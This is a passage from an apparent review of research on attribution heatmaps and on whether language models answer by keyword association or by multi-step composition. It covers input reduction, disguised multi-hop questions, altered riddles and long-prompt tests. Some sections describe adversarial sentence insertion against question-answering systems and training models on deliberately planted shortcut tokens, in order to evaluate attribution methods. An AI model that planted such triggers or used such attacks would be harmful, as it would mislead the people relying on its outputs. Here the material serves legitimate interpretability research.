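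Mudrakarta and colleagues examined an existing attack on models that answer questions about a passage of text. The attack adds a misleading sentence to the passage. One question asked where Victoria ranks in Australia by gross state product, and "Australia" had a high attribution score. Adding a sentence about Adelaide's rank in New Zealand didn't change the model's answer, but adding a similar sentence about Adelaide's rank in Australia did. Across 1,000 cases, the attack failed 63 percent of the time when the added sentence lacked a high-scoring noun or adjective from the question, and 40 percent of the time otherwise.

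All three systems predate large language models, and each learned a single task from a single dataset, so their percentages can't be carried over to current models. Researchers can still apply the procedure to current models, using attribution scores to predict the effect of an edit and a control edit to check the prediction.

### Removing words until one is left

In *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) extended deletion with a method called input reduction. They scored each word by input times gradient, deleted the lowest-scoring word, recomputed the scores and repeated this as long as the answer stayed the same. They also tried deleting other low-scoring words at each step to find the shortest input that kept the answer.

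One question about a passage on Nikola Tesla was "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" Input reduction shortened it to "did". The system still gave the correct answer, "Colorado Springs experiments", and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91. Across three tasks, the shortened inputs averaged between 1.5 and 2.3 words. People who received the shortened reading questions scored 31.7, while those who received the originals scored 80.6.

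This result does not by itself show that the system had only ever used the word "did", but the method sometimes exposes a real fault of this kind. One passage stated where two football teams, the Panthers and the Broncos, had practised. When the system was asked where the Broncos practised, "Broncos" had the lowest score, and deleting it left both the answer and the confidence almost unchanged. The system was neglecting the only word that identified which team the question was about.

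In other cases the remainder is misleading. Feng and colleagues used the same kind of image system as Mudrakarta and colleagues, who found that "color" was most often the highest-scoring word. Yet when Feng and colleagues reduced "What color is the flower?" to "flower?", the system still answered "yellow" with nearly the same confidence. Either word may have been enough, as in the redundant model with two tokens, where erasing one token has no effect as long as the other is present. If so, the surviving word is not the only one the system can use.

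Deleting words also changes the scores of those that remain. In a question about which company won a free advertisement, deleting one unimportant word turned "advertisement" from the most important word into the least important. A low erasure score therefore means only that deleting that word from that version of the question has little effect. It can't be used to predict the effect of deleting several low-scoring words together.

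Feng and colleagues explain the confident answers to "did" by the way the systems learned. Training rewarded high confidence in the right answer to real questions, but gave the systems no reason to be unsure about nonsense. To test this explanation, they trained the systems further to maximize

Σ log f(y | x) + λ Σ H(f(· | x̃)).

The first sum is over real questions x with correct answers y, and the second is over shortened questions x̃. H is entropy, which is highest when the system spreads its probability evenly over all the answers. λ sets the weight of the second sum.

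The reading system's accuracy on ordinary questions hardly changed, from 77.4 to 78.0 percent. But its shortened questions more than doubled in length, from 2.3 to 5.0 words on average, and the Tesla question now shrank only to "spend Astor money on ?" Although the extra training could also have changed how the system read ordinary questions, much of the original result seems to have reflected overconfidence about fragments.

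Newer models can become much less accurate when a deletion removes something the answer needs. *Large Language Models Meet Symbolic Provers for Logical Reasoning Evaluation* (2025) reports a test on 60 logic problems with the universal rules (statements of the form "all X are Y") deleted. GPT-4o's accuracy with a written chain of thought fell from 68.3 to 45.0 percent, which is 14 fewer correct answers. Llama-3.1-70B gave 7 fewer. If the models had answered mainly from background knowledge, deleting the rules should have made little difference.

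### Replacing names with descriptions

Deleting keywords often makes a question unanswerable. *Deceptive Semantic Shortcuts on Reasoning Chains* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) introduced a benchmark, EUREQA, that avoids this by replacing names with descriptions, so that someone with the relevant knowledge can still work out the answer.

One of their questions asks who produced the film *Gardener of Eden* and acted in *J. Edgar*. The answer is Leonardo DiCaprio. ChatGPT almost always gave his name even when the prompt contained only the two titles and the word "actor", so a correct answer to the full question is weak evidence of compositional inference. Li and colleagues then replaced *J. Edgar* with "Film A" and described Film A through other people and films. With three layers of description, ChatGPT answered "Adam Sandler", perhaps because it associates "Eden" with "Adam".

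Each layer of a EUREQA question concerns one hidden person or thing and gives two clues about it:

- a fact that connects it to something the question names, such as *Gardener of Eden*
- a relation that connects it to the hidden person or thing in the next layer.

The question gives a name at the end of the chain, and a solver can work back from it to the answer, one layer at a time. In the hard version of the benchmark, the fact in each layer fits several candidates, but both clues together fit only one. Li and colleagues made the shorter questions by removing layers from 300 five-layer questions. They kept only questions whose individual facts ChatGPT accepted as true, although accepting a statement is easier than recalling it.

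The models could write out their reasoning. In one condition, the prompt also included two worked examples that solved similar questions from the last layer to the first.

| Layers | GPT-4, with examples (%) | GPT-4, without examples (%) | ChatGPT, with examples (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76.0 | 60.3 | 53.3 |
| 2 | 63.7 | 50.0 | 40.0 |
| 3 | 61.7 | 51.3 | 39.2 |
| 4 | 63.7 | 52.7 | 39.3 |
| 5 | 61.9 | 46.9 | 39.0 |
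| 5, easy version | 81.8 | 66.4 | 47.0 |

Li and colleagues conclude that the models depend mainly on semantic associations. Another explanation is that longer chains are harder, as with the altered arithmetic problems in the STIM study. Even a model that reasons compositionally has another chance to make a mistake with each extra layer.

But the drop in accuracy doesn't seem to come from errors compounding across layers. If GPT-4 had an independent 76 percent chance of getting each layer right, its accuracy at five layers would be 0.76⁵, or about 25 percent. It was actually 61.9 percent, and nearly all of the fall came between one layer and two. The second layer replaces *J. Edgar* with "Film A", which removes one of the two names directly connected to the answer. Later layers hide only more remote details. This pattern would make sense if GPT-4 relied mostly on the clues closest to the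 answer. It could do so by association, or by using the remaining clue correctly and guessing among the few candidates that fit.

The easy version has the same ambiguity. It also has five layers, so length can't explain why GPT-4 did 20 points better on it. But each of its facts uniquely identifies a person or thing, so a careful reasoner could also skip the chain and answer from the first fact alone.

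Li and colleagues also used a separate model to turn names into vectors, then averaged the similarity between the answer and the other names in the question. GPT-4 was right more often when this average was higher. At equal similarity, its accuracy was about the same for short and long questions, particularly when similarity was low. Length therefore seems to affect accuracy mostly because longer questions contain names less similar to the answer.

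This is the study's best evidence for association, but it is still a correlation. A link between two similar names may also be better known, which would make it easier for a compositional model to recall. To check whether missing knowledge was the problem, the researchers gave GPT-4 a list of up to 20 candidates, including the correct one, for each clue that contained a name. Its accuracy on five-layer questions stayed at 62.0 percent. The lists didn't cover relations between two hidden people or things, so GPT-4 still had to recall those.

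Two doctoral students who could search the database that the questions came from averaged 95 percent on 50 of the five-layer questions. Their score shows that the answers can be found, but not that people could answer from memory.

Finally, Li and colleagues read 20 of GPT-4's wrong answers. In 80 percent of them, GPT-4 had settled on a plausible but wrong intermediate answer, such as Elon Musk for the founder of a rocket company when the other clues pointed to Jeff Bezos. They consider this proof that the model relies on semantic cues instead of reasoning. But GPT-4 seems to have combined the two, working through the chain step by step and relying on an association for one of the steps.

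### Two-step questions without a direct link

With only two steps in a chain, length matters less and researchers can control the associations more tightly. Suppose a prompt asks which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. The unstated intermediate answer, called the bridge entity, is 1984, and the final answer is the United States. A model could skip the year and name the country that occurs most often with Johansson.

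In 2025, Yang and colleagues prevented this shortcut by using questions whose first and last entities rarely occur together. According to *Opening the Black Box*, a survey by Pan, Liang and colleagues (2026), performance dropped by nearly a factor of three without such shortcuts. Scores on ordinary two-step questions can thus greatly exaggerate how well models compose. But direct association can't easily explain the roughly one-third of performance that remained, and Yang and colleagues found signs of the bridge entity inside the model when it answered without a shortcut.

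Pan and colleagues also describe a shortcut that involves no names. Models doing arithmetic without writing out the steps often ignored the order of the numbers, even for operations where it matters. Their performance collapsed when the researchers shuffled the premises.

Using invented facts rules out prior associations. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) reports training models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on made-up facts and then asking them two-step questions without allowing written reasoning. The models failed to combine two invented facts but could combine an invented one with a real one. The successes are strong evidence of composition, since the models can't have seen the first and last entities together. The failures are harder to interpret, because a fact learned in a short round of extra training may be less usable than one that a model met in many contexts.

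In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, Greenblatt (2026) combined real facts in unlikely ways. A typical question is "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?" Tesla died at 86, so the answer is radon, which has no obvious association with Tesla. The question types allow so many answers that always guessing the most common one would be right less than 5 percent of the time. The models had to answer immediately, without a chain of thought.

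GPT-4 correctly answered 9.7 percent of the two-step questions and 3.9 percent of the three-step ones. Claude Opus 4 reached 31 and 7 percent, and Gemini 3 Pro reached 60 and 34 percent. On four-step questions, every model was at or near chance. The Opus 4 and Gemini figures were boosted by filler, a count from 1 to 300 placed after the question, which gives the model more computation without adding relevant content. Without filler, Gemini correctly answered 46 percent of the two-step questions. Gemini 3 Pro has no setting that turns reasoning off. Greenblatt counted any response that came with reasoning as wrong, but acknowledged a small chance that some reasoning went undetected.

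These results contradict Leo Gao's January 2023 prediction that future models would still struggle to combine facts without writing out the steps. Gao proposed testing this by asking for the sum of uranium's atomic number and Euler's age at death. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro answered correctly in all 128 attempts.

Detkov, Karish and colleagues (2026), in *ImplicitHop*, separated the facts a model remembers from those it reads in the prompt. They built chains of real facts, such as the birth year of the director of *Jaws*, and excluded chains that a model could answer without composing. They then tested the same kind of question in three ways, with reasoning turned off:

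1. From memory, using only chains whose individual facts the model knew.
2. With the facts in the prompt under invented names, mixed with 16 decoy chains that used the same relations.
3. With the facts in the prompt under their real names, again with 16 decoys.

The second condition is a clean test of keyword association because the names have no prior associations and the relation words are the same in every chain. A model that picked one of the 17 chains at random would be right about 6 percent of the time. The open models DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron each answered every two-step question correctly and at least 94 percent of the three-step ones. They must have followed the names from one fact to the next.

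This ability has limits. At six steps, Kimi was right 29 percent of the time and the other two models were at chance. From memory, the three models correctly answered only 37 to 64 percent of the two-step questions and at most 12 percent of those with four or more steps. When the prompt was a bare list of connections among 50 to 60 labelled points, they could name a point two connections away only 9 to 40 percent of the time. None of these failures shows that the models answered by association, because a model that made a mistake while composing would fail too.

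Real names helped considerably. At six steps, accuracy was 36 to 71 percent with real names, 4 to 29 percent with invented names, and 2 to 6 percent from memory. Detkov and colleagues point out that with real names, the models could use both the prompt and their memory. Some of the gain may come from associations that make the right chain look more plausible than the decoys, and some may come from remembered facts that confirm a step.

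Longer documents are also harder than lists of facts. *CRiT-QA* (2026) presents counterfactual chains, which contradict what a model remembers, along with misleading paragraphs of the same type as the relevant ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave exactly the right answer to 44.9 percent of two-step questions, 45.1 percent of three-step ones and 40.7 percent of four-step ones. Four-step questions also come with more misleading paragraphs, so the small drop from three steps to four isn't purely an effect of chain length.

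Newer models have improved on long documents as well. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) reports that accuracy on four-step questions from the MuSiQue dataset rose from about 26 percent for Gemini 2 Flash-Lite to 49 percent for Gemini 3 Pro Preview, with no limit on reasoning. In another test, paraphrasing the questions hardly changed the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Flash, which was 33.1 percent on the originals, 32.6 percent after light paraphrasing and 35.8 percent after heavier paraphrasing. But a paraphrase normally keeps the names, so a model that answered from names would pass this test too.

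### Familiar wording with a different answer

The opposite test keeps the keywords but changes the question's meaning. If familiar wording triggers a remembered answer, the model should still give that answer when it is no longer correct.

*The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) altered 30 well-known riddles. In one, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and rides out on Sunday. The answer is that Sunday is the horse's name. In the altered version he rides out on Monday, so there is nothing to explain. The researchers asked nine models and 100 people for an answer and a short explanation, and gave credit for unintended answers if they made sense.

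| | Original riddles (%) | Altered riddles (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 98.8 | 30.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.1 | 43.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.8 | 91.1 |
| Average of nine models | 84.9 | 50.7 |
| People | 50.5 | 80.5 |

In over 90 percent of their errors on the altered riddles, the models looked for a trick that wasn't there. These errors don't necessarily show keyword association, because a question that ends "How is this possible?" implies that something needs explaining, and a model could recognise the form of a riddle without recalling a particular answer. However, people who read the same wording mostly gave the plain answer.

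Fascendini and colleagues therefore also tested how well each model remembered the original riddles, by giving it the first 40 percent of a riddle and measuring how closely it reproduced the rest. When a model remembered a riddle better, it was more likely to solve that riddle and less likely to solve the altered version, as one would expect if the old answer interfered. An increase of one standard deviation in this measure multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 1.43 for the original and by 0.76 for the altered version. The effect is modest, so memory of the exact text probably explains only part of the gap.

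Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each reproduced 43 percent of the riddles almost word for word, yet Gemini solved three times as many of the altered ones. Remembering a riddle well evidently doesn't force a model to repeat the original answer.

*PHANTOM RECALL* (Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study of the same kind, tested eleven models on 25 classic logic puzzles and 149 altered versions. The best models were nearly perfect on the originals but did much worse on the altered versions, often because they repeated the original puzzle's solution. Prompts that asked for more structured reasoning helped but did not close the gap.

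None of the nine models in the riddle study used an extended reasoning mode, in which a model writes a long chain of thought before answering. Results elsewhere suggest that this mode is not a dependable cure:

- On trick questions about common sense in *BrainBench* (2026), extended reasoning added only 3.3 percentage points for GPT-5.4 and 3.0 for Claude Opus 4.6. It lowered accuracy in several categories.
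- *Semantic Deception* (2025) tested simple additions with increasingly misleading verbal cues. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 did far better than GPT-4o, but DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 did worse than V3. R1's chance of a correct sum halved as the cues became stronger, and the reasoning models sometimes responded to the apparent sentence instead of doing the addition.

These findings differ from those of Lehmann and colleagues, whose models relied less on surface cues when they could write out their reasoning about rivers. This may be because writing helps a model retrieve and compare numbers once it has understood the question, but helps less if the wording has already led it to answer the wrong question. This could be tested directly by giving the altered riddles to the same models with and without extended reasoning.

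Together, the results from 2025 and 2026 rule out the strong claim that language models can only answer by association. Current models can combine two or three facts about invented names without writing out the intermediate steps, and some can do the same with real facts from memory. The weaker claim, that models sometimes answer by association, has held up better. In the first half of 2026, familiar wording could still lead a top model to a familiar wrong answer, even when the correct answer required almost no reasoning.

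### What a rewording test shows that a heatmap does not

Rewording a prompt can make the two hypotheses predict different answers. In the test with invented names and 17 chains, keyword association predicts about 6 percent accuracy and reliable composition predicts nearly 100 percent, so the models' perfect score on two-step questions very strongly favors composition over keyword association. A heatmap of the same prompt would be much weaker evidence, because high attribution scores on the names and relation words fit both hypotheses.

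Rewording also requires no baseline and no rule for dividing credit among tokens. It tests whether the model correctly answers a question that somebody could ask, which makes it easier to compare models with one another and with people.

But a model may handle a reworded question differently from the original. ChatGPT's failure on the disguised DiCaprio question doesn't prove that it used an association to answer the original. It may have composed successfully when the question had one step and failed when it had three. Success with invented names also doesn't prove that a model composes when it could rely on associations with familiar names instead. The riddle study comes closer to connecting the two versions, because it relates each model's memory of an original riddle to its success on the altered one.

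Attribution scores do concern the original question, so they can help a researcher choose which words to change. For example, if "sued" scores near zero in the prompt about the farmer and the plumber, the researcher can replace it with "was sued by" and see whether the answer changes.

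## Tests where the decisive input is known

The usual way to check an attribution method is to mask the words it ranks highest and see how much the output changes. On ordinary text, a large change shows that those words matter, but not how much the others do. *DMDIntel* (2026) reports that on HateXplain, a collection of posts labelled for hate speech, masking the words that integrated gradients ranked highest greatly reduced accuracy. But the method often concentrated on a few toxic keywords and overlooked other words that were essential in context. The masking result doesn't show whether the models relied only on those keywords or also used context that the method missed.

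Researchers can test whether an attribution method is right only when they already know which input the model used. They can write prompts in which only one part determines the answer, or train a model to depend on a word they choose.

### One example that settles the rule

*Can Input Attributions Interpret the Inductive Reasoning Process Elicited in In-Context Learning?* (Ye, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2024, revised version) took the first approach. In-context learning is when a model works out a task from examples in its prompt. Suppose the prompt contains "aa → aaaa" and "hh → hhhh" and then asks the model to continue "i →". The rule could be to double the number of letters, which gives "ii", or to add two letters, which gives "iii". A further example, "vvv → vvvvv", rules out doubling.

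In the basic setting, each prompt had ten examples. Nine fitted both rules, and one showed which rule was right. A method passed if it gave that example the highest score. A random choice would pass 10 percent of the time, or 20 percent if the deciding example only had to be among the top two.

Five of the six tasks had this design. In the sixth, associative recall, the prompt listed pairs such as "g → 3" and then asked for the value of "g". Ye and colleagues wrote 200 questions per task and tested six Llama 2, Gemma 2 and Mistral models with 2 to 27 billion parameters. They trained the models further on the tasks so that nearly all the answers would be right, and computed attribution scores only for correct answers. Models without this training showed similar patterns.

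Erasure generally did best. Among the gradient methods, the plain gradient norm came first in most of the six tasks, especially on the top-two measure, and integrated gradients came last in all of them. No method did well on the three tasks with rules about words and grammar. Some methods often failed even at associative recall, where the decisive example is the question followed by its answer, so comparing strings would be enough to find it. With the answer right next to a repeated keyword, this is about as pure a case of keyword association as one could design, and a method that misses it is poorly suited to detecting subtler associations.

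The table gives the erasure results for Gemma-2-2B, the smallest model. The second column comes from a separate check in which Ye and colleagues left out the settling example. Without it, the model tended to favour one of the two rules, and the column shows how often the model was right when that rule was the correct one.

| The two possible rules | Correct without the settling example, favoured rule (%) | Erasure, top 1 (%) | Erasure, top 2 (%) |
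|---|---|---|---|
| Letter in a fixed position, or the odd one out | 98.0 | 56.0 | 58.2 |
| Multiply the letters, or add some | 65.5 | 92.2 | 93.1 |
| Verb is "like", or object is a city | 100.0 | 50.3 | 56.1 |
| Verb ends in "-ing", or first word is "The" | 98.0 | 50.0 | 52.5 |
| Contains an adjective, or is in title case | 68.5 | 51.1 | 59.0 |

Four of the five top-1 results are close to 50 percent, and Ye and colleagues attribute this to the favoured rules. Each rule was correct in half of the questions. When the favoured rule was correct, the model could usually answer without the settling example, so erasing it changed little. Erasure could therefore identify the settling example in the other half of the questions, plus a few by chance.

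Erasure measures whether the example made a difference, and on this account it correctly found almost none in those cases. The answer key was wrong because it rested on the assumption that the model had used the example a careful reasoner would need. The keyword claim has the same problem, since knowing which words a question requires doesn't establish which words the model needed.

The explanation works less well for the last task. Gemma's preference for one rule was about as weak there as in the task about multiplying and adding, but erasure found the settling example only 51.1 percent of the time, compared with 92.2 percent in the multiplying and adding task. The model may have had strong preferences on individual questions that partly cancelled out in the average.

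The test also favored erasure. An example counted as decisive if removing it would leave the rule ambiguous, which is close to the definition of an erasure score, and Ye and colleagues acknowledge this bias. The bias can't explain why the gradient norm outperformed integrated gradients. They suggest that the cause is the path integrated gradients follows from a zero vector to the input. For the single word "excellent", that path might pass through something like "okay" and "good", but a whole prompt partway to zero may no longer pose the same task. This fits the distorted scores that Liu and colleagues found near the zero baseline in Llama-3.2. Using padding tokens as the baseline made the results worse.

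Gradient methods also tended to do worse on larger models, while asking the model which example had been most helpful worked better, particularly for associative recall and the task about letter positions. With 50 or 100 examples in the prompt, the models' own answers got worse, while the gradient methods held steady or improved even though the odds of guessing correctly fell as low as 1 percent. A method that works on a small model with a short prompt may therefore fail on larger models or longer prompts. This matters for the keyword claim because much of its support comes from small models, such as the 125-million-parameter one in Oh and Schuler's regression.

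Most of the methods also favoured examples near the beginning or end of the prompt in some tasks. For associative recall, integrated gradients was more accurate when the decisive example came near the end. A word's high score can therefore partly reflect its position in the prompt.

### Planted shortcuts

Training a model to use a particular cue gives a more reliable answer key. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, did this with film reviews and Wikipedia comments. They added made-up tokens to copies of some of the texts and let those tokens determine the labels. The shortcuts were of three types:

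- one token determines the label
- a token determines the label only if a certain other token is also present
- two tokens determine the label by which of them comes first.

They then checked that the models had learned the shortcuts. On test texts whose labels followed the planted rule, each of these models was right at least 99.7 percent of the time, while models trained only on the original texts were right 50 percent of the time. The models with the shortcut therefore both used it and needed it, which was not always true of the settling examples.

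For the longer film reviews, the next table gives the percentage of shortcut tokens that each method ranked at the top, meaning first for a single token and in the first two places for a pair. The LSTM is a recurrent network, a type of model that Transformers have largely replaced. LIME fits a surrogate model to randomly masked versions of the text.

| Model and method | One token (%) | Two tokens together (%) | Order of two tokens (%) |
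|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, gradient norm | 99 | 87 | 96 |
| BERT, input × gradient | 59 | 35 | 50 |
| BERT, integrated gradients, zero baseline | 59 | 35 | 50 |
| BERT, integrated gradients, mask baseline | 99 | 62 | 61 |
| BERT, LIME | 99 | 77 | 71 |
| LSTM, gradient norm | 100 | 50 | 52 |
| LSTM, input × gradient | 100 | 35 | 81 |
| LSTM, integrated gradients, zero baseline | 99 | 67 | 80 |

How well a method found a single decisive token predicted little about how well it found pairs. For the LSTM, input times gradient always found the single token but only 35 percent of the tokens in the second type of shortcut. The gradient norm was by far the best method for BERT but found only about half of the paired tokens in the LSTM. For BERT, integrated gradients with a zero baseline did no better than input times gradient.

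The results for pairs are particularly relevant to keyword association because a method can score 50 percent by always finding one of the two tokens and missing the other. Its heatmap would then show a single keyword even though the model had applied a rule about two. In the third type of shortcut, reversing the two tokens reverses the label. Even a method with a perfect score would not reveal this rule, because its heatmap would highlight the same two tokens in either order. Bastings and colleagues note that attribution scores don't reveal a model's logic or the interactions between its inputs.

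Because the planted tokens never occurred in the original texts, a method that ignored the model and highlighted unusual words would get a perfect score. The gradient norm evidently doesn't do this, since its results for BERT and the LSTM differed so much. But these figures measure only how often a method finds a cue that the model uses, not how often it highlights the same token in a model that ignores it.

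Real cues also determine the model's answer less completely than made-up tokens do. In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) trained GPT-2 to classify film reviews in which one actor's name went with positive reviews and another's with negative ones. Each name appeared in only about 0.3 percent of the training reviews. Inserting the "negative" actor into positive reviews lowered accuracy on them from 84.1 to 54.3 percent, and inserting the "positive" actor into negative reviews lowered accuracy there from 69.9 to 33.4 percent. The model was thus combining the name with the rest of the review. A heatmap that highlighted only the name would have shown a real shortcut but misrepresented how the model classified most reviews.

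### Confirming a cue and discovering one

In these tests, the experimenters knew which tokens to look for, whereas someone who inspects a heatmap for signs of keyword association often doesn't. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues studied this difference with image models in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022). They added a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a background blur to the training images of one class, such as hand X-rays of children before puberty. They counted a model as relying on the cue if adding it to other images switched the prediction to that class more than 85 percent of the time. For a normal model, the figure had to be below 10 percent for every cue.

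When the model relied on the tag in an image, the heatmaps usually highlighted it. On images without the tag, the heatmaps did not clearly show that the model was flawed. The blur was hard to detect with these methods even when the researchers knew about it, because it has no distinct outline to highlight.

The tag also received high scores in models that didn't rely on it. Adebayo and colleagues compared heatmaps with an ideal one that highlighted only the tag, using a similarity measure that is 1 for identical images. On a dog-breed task, gradient heatmaps had a similarity of 0.71 when the model relied on the tag and 0.76 when it didn't, so this measure couldn't be used to tell the two models apart.

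The measure may be part of the problem. In *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) found that heatmaps of pure noise scored 0.965 on Adebayo and colleagues' test for detecting a known cue, while ideal heatmaps scored 1. They trained a classifier to detect from a heatmap whether the model relied on a cue. On images of simple shapes, the classifier was right 80 percent of the time when the cue was a small square, 83 percent for a stripe and 72 percent for added noise, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

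Heatmaps therefore contain more information about hidden cues than Adebayo and colleagues' results suggest. But for each cue, the classifier learned from the heatmaps of 70 models that relied on the cue and 70 that didn't, which someone looking for an unsuspected cue wouldn't have. Cardozo and colleagues also conclude that people often can't see the information the classifier used.

Adebayo and colleagues asked 200 participants to rate, from 1 to 5, how likely they were to recommend a model for use, and warned only some of them that it might rely on a spurious cue. Participants who saw heatmaps gave a model that did rely on such a cue a median rating of 3, whether or not they had been warned. The only group that clearly rejected the faulty model, with a median of 2, had been warned and used TCAV, a method that measures the influence of a concept the user has named. Naming the suspected cue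 seems to have helped more than seeing a heatmap.

Discovery is also harder because real cues are rare among the tokens scanned. A hypothetical method might flag 95 percent of the tokens a model relies on and 5 percent of those it ignores. A researcher who starts with even odds that the model relies on "Eastwood" should be 95 percent confident once the method flags it. Another researcher, with no particular token in mind, might scan a 200-token review that contains one real cue. The method would flag about ten of the other tokens, so a flagged token would have only a 9 percent chance of being the cue.

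Adebayo and colleagues advise anyone who wants to confirm that a model relies on a visible cue to use inputs that contain the cue and compute the scores for the output it is supposed to favour. Even then, the result can depend on the method. Bastings and colleagues show a sentence from a film review in which the gradient norm gave "eastwood" the highest score of any token, input times gradient and LIME gave it the lowest, and integrated gradients gave it a middling one. A developer who suspected that the model reacted to famous names could have found evidence for or against this, depending on the method used.

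Some shortcuts do not correspond to any particular token. For example, a model might respond to the length of a question or to how many words two sentences share. Bastings and colleagues doubt that a person could spot even a simple rule about grammar and position from a dozen highlighted texts. People who look for shortcuts in heatmaps are therefore likely to find single-word shortcuts, whatever others the model has learned.

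### A password in a long prompt

Current models often read prompts with thousands of tokens. In *The Fragile Truth of Saliency* (2025), Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested attribution methods on such prompts by hiding one useful sentence in irrelevant text. The sentence gave "Yin" as the password for a made-up place, "the zone of Hagazin", and the prompt ended by asking for the password. After checking that the model answered correctly, they calculated how much of the total attribution score fell on the instructions, the password sentence and the question rather than on the irrelevant text.

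These are the results for Mistral-7B. The first row shows how a method would perform if it gave every token the same score. AT2, from Cohen-Wang and colleagues, learns how much weight to give each attention head, and TokenSHAP estimates Shapley values.

| Method | Score on relevant text, 1,000 tokens (%) | Score on relevant text, 10,000 tokens (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Equal scores | 7.2 | 0.7 |
| Gradient norm | 10.2 | 1.2 |
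| Input × gradient | 13.6 | 1.8 |
| TokenSHAP | 15.5 | 3.7 |
| AT2 | 20.4 | 5.6 |
| Attention Bias Optimization | 45.3 | 15.4 |

With 10,000 tokens, all the existing methods put more than 90 percent of the total score on irrelevant text. Even the new method, Attention Bias Optimization, put about 85 percent there. It gives each token an adjustable boost in attention and finds the sparse pattern of boosts that best promotes the answer.

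These percentages make the rankings look worse than they are. Only about 72 of the 10,000 tokens were relevant, so tiny scores on thousands of irrelevant ones can add up to most of the total. AT2's average score for a relevant token was roughly eight times its average for an irrelevant one, while the ratio for the gradient norm was only about 1.6.

Another experiment by Zhang and colleagues shows that the rankings can still be useful. They removed the lowest-scoring tokens from long documents and had Qwen3-14B answer questions about what was left. With AT2's scores, accuracy was 82.1 percent after they removed a tenth of the tokens and 56.0 percent after they removed nine-tenths. With nine-tenths removed, accuracy was 41.0 percent using the gradient norm and 3.6 percent using equal scores.

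In a sample heatmap from AT2, the misplaced scores fell mostly on punctuation and common function words such as "the". This error wouldn't make a model look as if it relied on keywords such as "Hagazin", but it could suggest a shortcut based on generic words. Mudrakarta and colleagues suspected such a shortcut in their image system, but their prefix test supported the suspicion independently.

This kind of mistake can happen without long filler. In the test that Pramanik and colleagues built from a story and a science passage, integrated gradients put more of its score on the irrelevant story for all four models. Because of the problem with the reported figures, only the direction of this result is usable.

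Zhang and colleagues also tested their suspicions about particular words by changing how strongly the model attended to them. In one problem, 20 percent of 20 students take contemporary dance, 25 percent of the remaining students take jazz, and the rest take hip-hop. The model calculated 25 percent of all 20 students and answered that 55 percent took hip-hop. When the researchers increased its attention to "remaining", it gave the correct answer, 60 percent. They did the same with hand-picked words in 50 problems that the model had apparently misread, and the model then solved 45.

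The improvement from boosting these words is better evidence that the model had neglected a word expressing a relation than a low attribution score is. It also suggests that the model could use the word once it attended to it. But the researchers chose both the problems and the words, and they would need to compare the results with boosting other words to show how much of the improvement came from choosing the right ones.

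### When the method produces the pattern

If a method tends to favour conspicuous words regardless of what the model does, its heatmaps will suggest keyword reliance even where there is none. The image models that ignored the hospital tag may be an example. For text, summing unsigned scores over word pieces or holding attention weights fixed could make a compositional model look associative.

An attribution method's accuracy may also depend on how many words matter to the answer. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) compared methods on Llama-3.1-8B. Several were competitive when the answer depended on a single span of text, as in questions about a fact or a passage. On film reviews, where the evidence is spread over many words, all of them did much worse except the method the paper introduces. Attribution methods may therefore be most accurate when a model depends on a few words, and least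 accurate in the cases that would count against the keyword claim.

To judge how strong the evidence from a highlighted keyword is, a researcher would need to know how often the method highlights a keyword that the model relies on and how often it highlights one that the model ignores. The closer these rates are, the weaker the evidence. The first rate can be measured with planted shortcuts. Measuring the second requires running the same method on the same text with a model that has learned to ignore the word.

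Both rates together would show only whether the model relied on the keyword, which a compositional model also does. The missing experiment is to train two models that give the same answers to the test questions, one that responds to certain words in any order and one that has to use the relation between them. If an attribution method gave both models similar scores, its heatmaps couldn't support either account. If the scores differed consistently, researchers would have evidence for inferring a model's mechanism from its heatmaps, at least for models and questions like those in the experiment.

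## Attribution when the model writes its answer step by step

When asked which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born, a model might first write a short chain of thought: "Johansson was born in 1984. Los Angeles hosted the 1984 Summer Olympics." These two sentences, called the generated prefix, are part of the model's input when it writes "United States". A heatmap for "United States" could give most of the score to "Los Angeles" and almost none to "Johansson". The heatmap might be accurate for the last step, but it wouldn't show how the model arrived at Los Angeles.

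Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability*, describe a general problem with reasoning models. The intermediate tokens absorb the attribution, so little of it reaches the original question.

### Five choices behind a heatmap

Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, argues that attribution scores for generated text have no fixed meaning until the researcher has specified five things, which together make up the "contract":

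- the number to explain, such as a token's logit or its probability
- what to hold fixed
- the output to explain, such as one token or a whole sentence
- the process that produces the text, such as writing from left to right
- which tokens are eligible to receive a score.

Suppose a model translates "The dog is black." as "Le chien est noir." and a researcher wants to explain "noir". If all the earlier tokens can receive scores, the scores concentrate on "Le chien est", because those words help to predict what comes next. If only the prompt tokens can receive scores and the French words are fixed, meaning that they stay in the model's input but the attribution method doesn't vary them, the scores concentrate on "black". The researcher could also explain the whole French sentence from the prompt, and would use each of the three heatmaps to answer a different question.

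Nguyen measured how much the choices matter by applying integrated gradients to OLMoE-1B-7B, a small open model, on 120 factual questions. When all earlier tokens could receive attribution, the generated prefix received 29 percent of the total absolute score, the question 25 percent, and the system prompt 10 percent. The other 36 percent went to formatting tokens, especially the one that marks the start of the text. The answers were at most 16 tokens long, and none included a chain of thought, which can be far longer and might receive a larger share.

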